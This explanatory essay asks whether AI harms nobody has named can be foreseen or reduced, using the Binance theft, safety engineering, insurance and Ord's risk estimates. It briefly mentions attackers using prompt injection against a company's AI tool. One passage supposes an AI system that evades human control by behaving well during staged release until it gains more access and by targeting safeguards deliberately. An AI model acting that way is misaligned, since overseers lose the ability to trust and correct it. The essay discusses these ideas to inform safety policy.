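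On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and North Korea denies it. Binance's own account, as told in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), goes like this:

1. In June an employee on the team that builds Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the team.
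2. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer, along with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft. The first 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left in four minutes.

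*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the first employee clicked on a malicious advert while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The second downloaded the code as an "assignment" for the interview.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. The poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions were classic methods, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, but readers can follow Segal's main advice, to run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, without buying it.

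His claim is about what the hackers needed, which may differ from what they used. The fake recruiter shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos. Landymore speculates that AI may have made them, and if so, it made an old trick more convincing.

The fake interview was no surprise. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had warned about the technique for years. *The Human Firewall*, which Binance put online before the theft, describes hostile groups that use job seekers to get inside a target company or impersonate trusted people to deceive its staff. Binance said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. It is hard to accuse Binance of neglect, since it knew about the danger and defended against it, but the hackers still got in.

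Segal also says few people had asked what hackers could do with companies' AI tools. But the NCSC had done so 17 months earlier. It noted that companies were connecting AI to their data and systems, said attackers would "almost certainly" exploit this, and warned that they could already use an AI system to reach the wider systems behind it. Red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had also been tricking AI agents into misusing their access. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted more attacks on weaknesses in AI systems. However, the method it describes for attacking AI in applications is to corrupt a model's training data, which is not what happened at Binance.

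The Straits Times does not say whether the hackers tricked Binance's tool or used the access it already had. If they used its access, the tool was not very different from a stolen key card. If they tricked it, they may have used something like prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI system to follow, and the NCSC had named that too. Either way, people had foreseen that hackers could use an AI tool in this general way, but nobody seems to have described it as a step in a theft of this size.

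### Surprises that nobody seems to have predicted

None of the four cases belongs in this category, but AI models sometimes behave in ways that apparently nobody predicted. The Centre for Future Generations' *Unexpected capabilities* reports that ChatGPT replied with a definition of "distribute" when two researchers asked it to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". Models have also suddenly become able to answer questions in Farsi after their developers made them bigger.

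Even the strange reply may have been foreseeable. The two researchers suggested that the word was in the model's vocabulary but almost never appeared in its training text, so the model had learned almost nothing about it. Someone who had compared the vocabulary with the training text might have predicted trouble, although probably nobody would have thought to do so.

The Centre for Future Generations also gives a general reason to expect more surprises. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, the testers know it can lie, but if it never lies, they know only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. They also don't know how many abilities they have missed. This is a good argument that companies will keep releasing models with unknown abilities, but an unknown ability can cause a harm that people already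 foresee. For example, a model that unexpectedly learns Farsi could help criminals defraud Farsi speakers, and fraud is already a widely recognized risk of AI.

So in all four cases, a minister's staff could have read a document that described at least the general danger. This is evidence against the critics' factual premise, but not against many critics' recommendation to work on dangers that people already suspect.

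### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff, an American psychologist, demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He also told some readers which outcome had supposedly occurred. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

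Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found in 1995 that the bias also affects judgments of blame. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding before any flood had happened, and about a quarter said it should. They gave another group the same evidence but told them that a flood had happened, and more than half found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

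Dated documents give some protection against this. The NCSC published its warning in May 2025, which is solid evidence that somebody had thought of the danger by then. But hindsight can make the match look closer than it is, and the warning seem more urgent than it would have seemed at the time. The NCSC's point about AI connected to company systems takes up a few lines in a long assessment, and before October 2026 a reader had no special reason to pay them particular attention.

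The arithmetic about DeepSeek has a similar weakness. It works with the estimate that computing needs halve every eight months, but with the 16-month estimate from 2020, the same fall in cost would have taken more than five years. Both estimates were available in the summer of 2024, although the newer, eight-month estimate was the better guide because it was about language models.

### Selection among predictions and cases

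People have made so many predictions about AI that some were bound to come true. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* alone presents scenarios for eight kinds of digital attack, as well as physical and political ones. In one scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which joins the other robots at a ministry and kills the finance minister. Nothing like that seems to have happened. The paper says that its scenarios are neither definitive forecasts nor a complete list, and that people will undoubtedly invent misuses it does not foresee.

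Suppose experts publish 200 warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true. About ten will come true, and afterwards a journalist will be able to find an expert who predicted each of them. A minister who reads all 200 beforehand cannot tell which ten those will be. An old warning therefore refutes the claim that nobody could have imagined the danger, but it does not show that the minister should have acted on that warning rather than the other 199.

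The choice of cases is a problem too. Four cases cannot establish how often AI's surprises are foreseeable. If half of all surprises were foreseen by nobody, four picked at random would still include none of those about one time in 16:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

These four cases were not picked at random. All are famous, and the chatbot case has a well-known precursor in ELIZA. A fairer test would draw surprises at random from a long list and search equally hard for early warnings of each. Another could collect every warning published before a certain date and count how many came true.

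Even a random draw from the list would probably make AI's surprises look more foreseeable than they are. A harm is listed only if somebody recognises it and connects it to AI, which is easier when people already have a name for that kind of harm.

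## Can a measure reduce a harm that nobody has named?

A lifeboat is useful whether the ship hits an iceberg, catches fire or sinks for a reason nobody ever discovers. The shipbuilder has to know that ships sink, that people drown and how many people will be on board, but doesn't need a list of everything that can sink a ship. This example counts against the critics' premise that a policy needs a target.

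Lifeboats are a general measure because they limit the damage whatever the cause, while an iceberg patrol is a targeted measure that helps only against icebergs. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006), a philosopher's account of engineering practice, uses the Titanic to show why ships need general measures. The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a new ship for which the best calculations show that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved, because the ship is so safe. He would install them anyway, because the calculations might be wrong, and it is hard to see how the chance of such an error could be included in them.

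Engineers similarly design bridges with safety factors. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load it is expected to face. Hansson lists five things that such factors guard against, including poor materials, human error and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, wants to apply the method to catastrophes that nobody has foreseen, because it does not require knowing what would cause the failure. But engineers can state a bridge's strength in tonnes, and there is no such number for AI.

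### Many causes, few channels

A general measure can reduce harms that nobody has named when many causes of harm depend on the same few conditions. Whatever makes an AI system go wrong, it needs access to something it can damage. To do a lot of damage, it usually also has to reach many people or machines, act faster than people can react, or do something that nobody can undo. Restricting any of these reduces the damage from every cause that depends on it. For example, denying an AI agent permission to delete a hospital's records protects them whether the threat is a bug, a hacker or a misunderstanding that nobody has imagined.

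Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), put this into arithmetic. For a danger to cause extinction, it has to start a catastrophe, the catastrophe has to become global, and the global catastrophe has to kill everyone or prevent recovery. If the probabilities of these steps are 20%, 50% and 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

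Halving any of the three halves the result. So a measure that makes catastrophes in general less likely to spread is useful even if nobody knows how the next one will start.

Perhaps the best evidence that general measures work comes from public health. In 2003 SARS, a disease new to medicine, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. Health workers began isolating patients and tracing their contacts before anyone had identified the virus. There was no vaccine, but the outbreak was over within months, after about 8,000 cases. Isolation worked because people with SARS mostly spread it after they were visibly ill. People with COVID-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms, and the same methods failed to contain it in most countries. So isolation can stop a disease that nobody has named, but only if the disease has the right features, and general measures for AI likewise depend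 on the features of the harm.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small group of users and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law review article, recommends something similar called structured access, in which the developer limits how people can use, modify and copy a model. Staged release relies on a harm appearing on a small scale and early enough for the company to stop the rollout.

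A measure can reduce a harm even if nobody has guessed its cause. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A hospital that tried the tool alongside its doctors for a few months could have found the problem by counting missed cases, even if nobody had thought about antibiotics.

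A small trial will miss harms that appear only on a large scale. If a chatbot slightly shifts its users' political views, nobody may notice it among a thousand testers, but the effect on a hundred million voters could decide an election. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it also can't take the model back.

### Separation of critical systems

Separation works if a harm has to travel along a connection that somebody can cut. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for British policymakers, calls for "red lines" that would keep autonomous agents out of critical functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. The briefing argues that predicting every risk from general-purpose AI may be impossible, so some measures should make harm less likely wherever people use the technology.

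Some connections are easy to overlook. A company may isolate its computers and still let hackers in through an employee, as Binance did. Unrelated organisations may also depend on the same AI model and so share its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread around the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Separation also has drawbacks. In *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (2012), Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues compare separation to the firebreaks that stop a forest fire, but ask whether the same barriers would keep out useful ideas and technologies. For example, a power company that bans AI agents loses the agent that would have spotted a failing transformer.

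Measures can also put time between events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then tightened the rules for circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during most of the trading day stops the whole market for 15 minutes, whatever the reason. This happened four times in March 2020 because of a pandemic, which the rule did not mention. Economists disagree about how much good such halts do, and the rule can only respond to harms that affect the index it tracks.

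### Backups and manual fallback

A backup helps if the damaged thing is replaceable and the backup survives whatever destroyed the original. At Fukushima in 2011, a 14-metre tsunami went over sea walls built for a 5.7-metre wave. Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues explain that the plant's designers had placed the backup generators assuming the walls would hold. Underestimating the tsunami therefore defeated both the walls and the generators.

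Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surrounded by clay, deep in rock. Hansson says that a standard risk analysis would not call for all of these independent barriers, but if the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay may still contain the waste.

An AI system makes a poor backup for another AI system if both use the same underlying model. People are a better alternative, as long as they can still do the job quickly enough. If a hospital has relied on AI to read its scans for ten years, it may not have enough radiologists with recent practice to take over.

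### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, even if no law named that harm in advance. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers that regulators have missed, and it knows its own product better than they do. But under the law of negligence, a victim usually has to show that the company failed to guard against something it should have foreseen. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. A company that might have to pay may release a system more slowly or to fewer customers, even though it can't take specific precautions against a danger it has never imagined.

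Liability works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to a company and find that the company can pay. Contracts can also shift the cost to customers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The main exception is intellectual property claims. The customer therefore bears most of any larger loss.

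Ordinary business insurance lends some support to Howell, who prefers insurance to risk management. According to CSIS, insurers wrote most of today's broad policies before generative AI became widespread, and these policies generally cover AI losses without mentioning AI. So the policies protected companies against harms that neither the insurer nor the company had in mind when they signed.

But this protection may not last. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Start-ups and specialists are trying to fill the gap, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), whose author works for one of them. According to CSIS, specialists will cover at most $25–50 million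 per customer.

Insurers are wary partly because AI losses may all come at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost certainly pay less than $150 million. If all the customers use the same model and one fault would hit them all, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer may go bankrupt.

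Governments have dealt with this problem before by covering the largest losses themselves, as America did for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. The scheme would not need a list of causes, although somebody would have to decide which losses count as AI losses. But money cannot make up for some harms, such as the attack Kolt imagines, in which a flaw in aviation AI is used to kill as many people as the 11 September attacks did, setting off a war.

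### When does a general measure beat a targeted one?

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same. Call the share of expected loss that comes from unnamed causes *u*, so that named causes account for the remaining 1 − *u*. The targeted measure prevents a share *s* of the loss from named causes and does nothing about the rest. The general measure prevents a share *g* of all loss. Then:

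Loss prevented by the targeted measure = *s* × (1 − *u*)

Loss prevented by the general measure = *g*

The general measure is better when *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *u*). If the targeted measure prevents 90% of the loss from named causes and the general measure prevents 30% of all loss, they break even when *u* is two thirds:

| Share of loss from unnamed causes (*u*) | Targeted measure prevents | General measure prevents |
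|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 67% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 18% | 30% |

With these illustrative numbers, the critics are right to prefer targeted measures unless most of the danger comes from harms nobody has named. Whether anyone can estimate *u* is a separate question.

But 90% is a high estimate of *s* for a targeted measure, because *s* covers the losses from all named causes together. A law against voice-cloning fraud does nothing about biological weapons. If ten named harms cause equal losses and a law prevents 90% of one of them, *s* is only 9%. A general measure that prevents 30% of all loss for the same price would then be better even if there were no unnamed causes.

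Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that it makes sense for a government with a large enough budget to pay for several kinds of defence, because each extra pound spent on one kind tends to achieve less than the last.

### Is *g* itself unknown?

A sceptic can reply that the example is circular because it assumes that a general measure prevents 30% of the loss from unnamed causes. Nobody can test the measure against those causes, so it might prevent 30% of the loss from named causes and none of the loss from unnamed ones.

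This objection changes the result. Suppose that unnamed causes account for 80% of expected loss. The targeted measure prevents 90% of the loss from named causes, which is 18% of the total. The general measure prevents 30% of the loss from named causes, which is 6% of the total. To match the targeted measure, it has to prevent another 12% of the total, which is 15% of the loss from unnamed causes. If unnamed causes account for half of expected loss, it has to prevent 60% of the loss from them. If it prevents none of that loss, the targeted measure prevents more loss overall whenever named causes account for any.

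Experience doesn't settle how much a measure reduces harms that nobody has named. Rundmo (2018) concludes in *Is It Possible to Prevent Unforeseen Events?* that prevention is possible, but that nobody can know afterwards which events a measure prevented or how well it worked. Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues ask "how general is general resilience?" and admit that only a few case studies show how well it works over the long run.

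Still, people can test a safeguard without telling its operators what will go wrong. A hospital can switch off its computers one morning and see whether the wards cope. Kolt suggests paying members of the public to find faults in high-risk AI systems, then secretly planting some faults to see whether anyone finds them. Whoever plants a fault has thought of it, so this isn't quite a test of whether people can find faults nobody has imagined. But if people regularly find faults they had no reason to expect, that is some evidence that they will find others. And *g* doesn't have to be exact if a measure is cheap and its benefits against named causes alone would justify its cost, because any protection against unnamed causes is extra.

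### Known consequences, unknown causes

The sceptic can also object that these measures deal only with known kinds of consequence. Lifeboats are for people who would otherwise drown, and circuit breakers are for falling prices. Somebody had to think of those dangers first, so on this view general measures are just targeted measures with broader targets.

Supporters should concede most of this, since nobody can design a safeguard against a harm they know nothing about. But the critics' premise required a description of the harm, and describing its consequences is often enough. A city that has prepared for a long power cut has reduced the danger even from one that starts in a way nobody imagined. Whether to call this harm an unknown unknown, when power cuts were on the city's list, is mostly a question of words.

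The "no target" argument therefore fails when a new cause produces familiar damage, but it is much stronger when the damage itself is unfamiliar. Familiar damage is a broad category. Recent surprises from AI included delusions and suicide in the chatbot cases and stolen money in the Binance theft, all of which doctors and police had dealt with long before AI.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, centre their AI policy on resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. But they accept that they could be wrong and doubt that experts will ever agree. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no exact model, as there is for poker. They therefore want policies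 that help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them are false.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Marchant and Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse its risks or take precautions before harm occurs, or rely on liability or resilience once it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think analysis and precaution suit AI badly because the risks are so difficult to work out before people use a system. They think liability is better, but it is often unclear who caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work. By resilience they mean preparing beforehand so that harm does less damage.

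Many of the measures that Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues recommend would be useful whatever happens with AI. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems, requiring reports of harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They call such policies "no regret", which goes a bit too far, because the money could have gone to something else. They accept that more general resilience may turn out not to be worth its cost.

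Other measures depend on Narayanan and Kapoor being right about AI. They cautiously recommend competition between developers, freely available models and several regulators, but admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course.

They mostly oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge is already widespread and costs are falling, so they think limits would be hard to enforce. A country that relies on limits is also vulnerable if a model leaks. To stop biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which works no matter how a terrorist got the instructions.

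This argument is harder to apply to hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. That may be true once defenders have had time to fix the flaws. Anthropic gave defenders that time with Claude Mythos Preview by giving them the model and withholding it from everyone else. Its decision combined resilience with temporary nonproliferation, so the two are less opposed than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

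### Algorithmic preparedness

Kolt is more worried about leaving safety to AI companies. They compete to build the most capable systems and don't pay for harms that are spread across society, so he expects them to spend too little on preventing such harms. He offers five principles for regulation, which he calls "algorithmic preparedness":

1. Anticipate and reduce large-scale harm as well as immediate harm.
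2. Use a variety of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.
3. Choose safeguards that still work as AI systems become more numerous and more complex.
4. Keep trying new kinds of regulation and testing whether they work.
5. Give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Varied safeguards do the most to reduce harms that nobody has named. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, both will fail together one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same mistake defeats both, as happened at Fukushima. Kolt would also like variety among regulators, perhaps with private auditors competing to check AI systems, though companies might then hire the most lenient auditor.

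The principles can also conflict. Kolt doubts that people can supervise large numbers of fast AI systems at a reasonable cost, so he wants regulators to use more AI themselves. But an AI auditor that uses the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots, in which case the two safeguards would not be independent.

Anticipating harms and attending to the worst outcomes are less useful against harms that nobody has named. Kolt draws on the maximin rule, which says to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is reasonable under Knightian uncertainty, but it doesn't solve unawareness, because a minister can compare only the worst outcomes that somebody has thought of.

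### Harms that would get past general measures

Some harms are enormous from the start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, which does global damage before anyone can respond on a smaller scale. Other harms grow too fast for people to react. Staged release would not protect against an AI failure of either kind if it first happened after the model was in use everywhere, and the failure might leave nobody to pay compensation.

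A harm can also be so slow that nobody recognises it. Builders used asbestos widely before people understood its effects on health. If AI gradually made people worse at reasoning or less willing to trust each other, no alarm would go off and nobody would have a reason to use the backup. Diversity might help a little. Jebari argues that almost any kind makes a system stronger, because nobody can predict which kind will matter. If some schools never used AI tutors, researchers could compare their pupils with everyone else's. But somebody would still have to think of the comparison and know what to measure.

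Safeguards that fail independently in accidents may also fail together against an intelligent opponent. A flood would hit a backup generator only by chance, but a hacker might target it deliberately, and so might an AI system trying to avoid human control. Such a system could behave well throughout a staged release and wait to act until it had more access.

Jebari proposes building sealed underground refuges for catastrophes that get past every other safeguard, with enough people living in them at all times to repopulate the Earth. The refuges would protect only the people inside, but they would work against many causes that nobody has thought of, provided that the harm could not get in.

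## Can anyone estimate how much risk remains unforeseen?

The choice between a general measure and a targeted one depends partly on how much of the danger comes from causes that nobody has identified. Nobody can study those causes individually, but statisticians can sometimes estimate how often new ones will appear without knowing what they will be.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War, while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Good published it in 1953, and biologists now use it to work out how much a wildlife survey has missed. The estimate is:

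Chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

Suppose a government has 500 reports of harm from AI. An official sorts them into types and finds that 60 types appear only once:

60 ÷ 500 = 0.12

So there is about a 12% chance that the next report will be of a type that none of the 500 belongs to.

This works because any report in the pile can be treated as if it had just arrived. It would have been a surprise only if no other report in the pile was of the same type, which is true of 60 reports, or 12% of the pile. The next report should be much like those already in the pile, so its chance of being a surprise should also be about 12%.

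With 500 reports, the estimate is fairly accurate in theory. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives its worst-case average squared error as about 0.62 divided by the number of observations. The square root of 0.62 ÷ 500 is about 0.035, so the typical error is at most about 3.5 percentage points. This holds only if the reports are independent and come from a fixed mix of types.

Software testing comes close to meeting those conditions. *STADS* (2018) describes a test in which a program fed 63.6 million altered files to image-reading software over 12 hours. Each file made the software follow a path through its code, and 447 paths came up only once. The chance that the next file would reveal a new path was therefore about seven in a million (447 divided by 63.6 million). After another 12 hours, it was less than one in a million. The software had not crashed yet, and a first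 crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance that the next file would cause a crash was no higher than these figures. But the figures apply only to files the testing program could produce.

### What the 12% leaves out

The 12% is a share of reports, but governments care more about the share of harm. Suppose 100 more reports arrive, and 12 of them are of new types. If every incident costs $100,000, the new types account for 12% of the loss. If one of the 12 costs $100 million instead, they account for 92%. The Good-Turing estimate is the same in both cases because it gives only the total probability of unseen types, so a minister cannot tell from it whether those types are all minor or include something terrible.

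*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to machine learning, to estimate how often a system will face situations that its training data barely cover. To account for severity, it weights each situation by how much a mistake would matter. In its example of a wristband that recognises what its wearer is doing, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking has a weight of 0.2. But people can choose weights only for situations that someone has thought of.

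AI also changes too quickly for the method. Many of the 500 reports would be about models that companies have since replaced, and a model with new abilities might cause new types of harm far more often than old reports suggest. The reports also aren't independent. After newspapers covered people who had become deluded while talking to chatbots, others with similar experiences were probably more likely to come forward. Extra reports like these increase the total and leave fewer types with only one report, so the estimate falls even though nobody is safer.

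Incident reports leave out harms that nobody has recognised. A company may also choose not to report an incident that embarrasses it, and human extinction would leave nobody to report it.

The estimate also depends on how finely the official sorts the reports. If she uses ten broad categories such as "fraud" and "injury", each may contain several reports, which would make the estimate zero. If she treats every combination of model, victim and method as a separate type, all 500 reports may be unique, and the estimate would be 100%. The same issue arose when Pal and colleagues sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. About 95% of the admissions fell into types with fewer than five cases. Broader categories such as "heart disease" would have given a much lower figure.

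The estimate is more useful for comparisons. If an agency keeps its categories and reporting rules fixed, and the figure rises from 12% to 25% after a new generation of models comes out, the agency has good reason to investigate, even if neither figure is accurate. Researchers can also try similar counting on scenarios that experts imagine, although those aren't a random sample.

### Toby Ord's 1 in 30

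There are no piles of reports about the end of civilisation, so anyone who wants a number for the worst unforeseen risks has to rely on judgement. The best-known number comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. By this he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. His main estimates are:

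| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

So Ord thinks unforeseen risks are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's future, and make up roughly a fifth of the total risk. That share is well below the two thirds at which the general measure became better than the targeted one in the earlier break-even example.

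But the 1 in 30 isn't an estimate of unforeseen danger from AI. AI has its own line in the table, and a catastrophe that AI caused in an unforeseen way might belong there instead. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird lists five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and isn't sure which of them Ord's 1 in 10 for AI includes.

Ord does not claim much precision. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says that his numbers are subjective and that someone could read the whole book without feeling compelled to accept them. He published them because a "serious" risk might mean one in a million or something much higher, and he thought readers would want to know which he meant. According to a note to the table, each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower",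 which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen risks. Aird thinks even this is surprisingly precise for such a topic.

Ord also gives his reasons in the interview. He didn't go lower because people 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to predict what now look like the greatest risks, and the few who tried did not do well. He admits that he is less able to explain why he didn't go higher. One reason is that he sees a decent chance that humanity will get its act together this century, which would reduce risks of every kind. Wiblin suggests another, which is that the table already covers computing, biology and physics, so there may not be much left. (Koehler proposes "killer philosophy".)

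New evidence can change an estimate of a named risk. *The Precipice Revisited* explains that climate scientists used to think a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. They have since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. It is hard to think of a measurement that would similarly refine the 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks.

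Natural dangers are different, because humans have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been:

0.99^2000 ≈ 0.000000002

Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. Toby Ord puts it at less than 1 in 2,000 per century. This limit covers undiscovered natural dangers as well as known ones, so it is a rare case in which someone can say how large an unforeseen risk could be. One worry is that our survival may be weak evidence, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. In any case, the argument doesn't work for advanced AI, because people have lived with it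 for only a few years.

Astronomers also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. They think about 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across have orbits that come near the Earth's, and they believe they have found about 95% of these, partly because new ones now turn up less often. This method works because the asteroids existed before the search began, whereas people keep creating new technological dangers during the search. Ord suggests plotting when each existential risk was discovered to see whether few remain to be found, but he sees no particular sign that this is so.

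### Are the newest risks the worst?

In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020), Michael Dickens observes that the newer risks in Ord's table tend to have higher probabilities. Ord gives very low probabilities to asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout history. He gives higher ones to nuclear war and climate change, which became dangers in the twentieth century, and the highest to AI and engineered pandemics, which depend on technology that was still immature in 2020. If the trend continues, technologies nobody has thought of yet will bring even greater risks. Dickens quotes Ord's point that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the dangers in the book. Nuclear fission, for example, was not discovered until 1938.

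Dickens adds that some dangers may already be possible without anyone noticing. America built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists took almost 40 years to realise that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out the sun and crops fail.

Dickens is no more than 50% confident in the argument. Its obvious weakness is that the trend is in Ord's opinions, not in actual catastrophes, since none of these has happened. People may overrate dangers they know little about. Asteroids might look scarier if humanity had not survived them for so long, and new technologies have no such record. Dickens finds this explanation unconvincing because modern technology is unprecedented and America and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once.

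Aird gives the sceptics some more evidence in a comment on Dickens's post. He points out that people used to worry that nuclear weapons would end the world in ways that no longer seem to warrant concern. Some Manhattan Project scientists, for instance, feared that a bomb might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans. Once people rule out a danger like this, they stop listing it among serious risks, so the list makes newly discovered dangers seem worse than they usually turn out to be. Aird considers this weak evidence, but he thinks the same of the nuclear winter example.

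Another commenter, Stefan Schubert, suggests that few risks may be truly unknown because Ord's categories are so broad, although they could still contain dangers nobody has imagined. Dickens had tried to test this idea by listing every way humanity might end. He gave up after about a dozen entries, including a "global loss of motivation to reproduce".

Dickens finds most persuasive the counter-argument that AI matters more than anything unknown. A superintelligent AI could take control of the future away from humans, and it is hard to see how an unknown technology could do worse. A friendly one might be able to deal with most other risks, including unforeseen ones.

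Dickens found only one other published estimate of unknown risks. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1% over 100 years. Ord's figure is 33 times higher, far more than a factor of 3. Neither number is reliable enough to base a budget on. Both estimates put the risk from unforeseen causes well above the risk from nuclear war, but that could be because the same few arguments persuaded everyone involved.

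Dickens isn't sure that much should change even if he is right about the size of unknown risks. He notes that known risks seem easier to reduce and that the world already neglects them, which weighs against the obvious response of spending more on making civilisation robust in general. Many of the critics would welcome this argument.

### Policies have unforeseen effects too

So far the question has been how likely an unforeseen harm is. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, starts from the fact that our own actions also have effects that nobody has thought of, and that these could be good or bad. Anthony DiGiovanni writes for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including those who will live in the distant future. His argument goes roughly like this:

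1. To prefer policy A to policy B because it is better for everyone, you need some reason to expect that A has better consequences overall. You don't need exact numbers, but you do need grounds for thinking that you would favour A if you could add up all the consequences.
2. If your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such grounds.
3. Because there are so many outcomes we are unaware of, or only vaguely aware of, our picture of any policy's total consequences is that coarse.
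4. So nobody can justify preferring any policy to any other because it is better for everyone.

Standard expected value does not solve this problem. The conservationist with the moth could add a term for "everything else" to her sum, but she would have to estimate how likely it was and how good or bad it would be.

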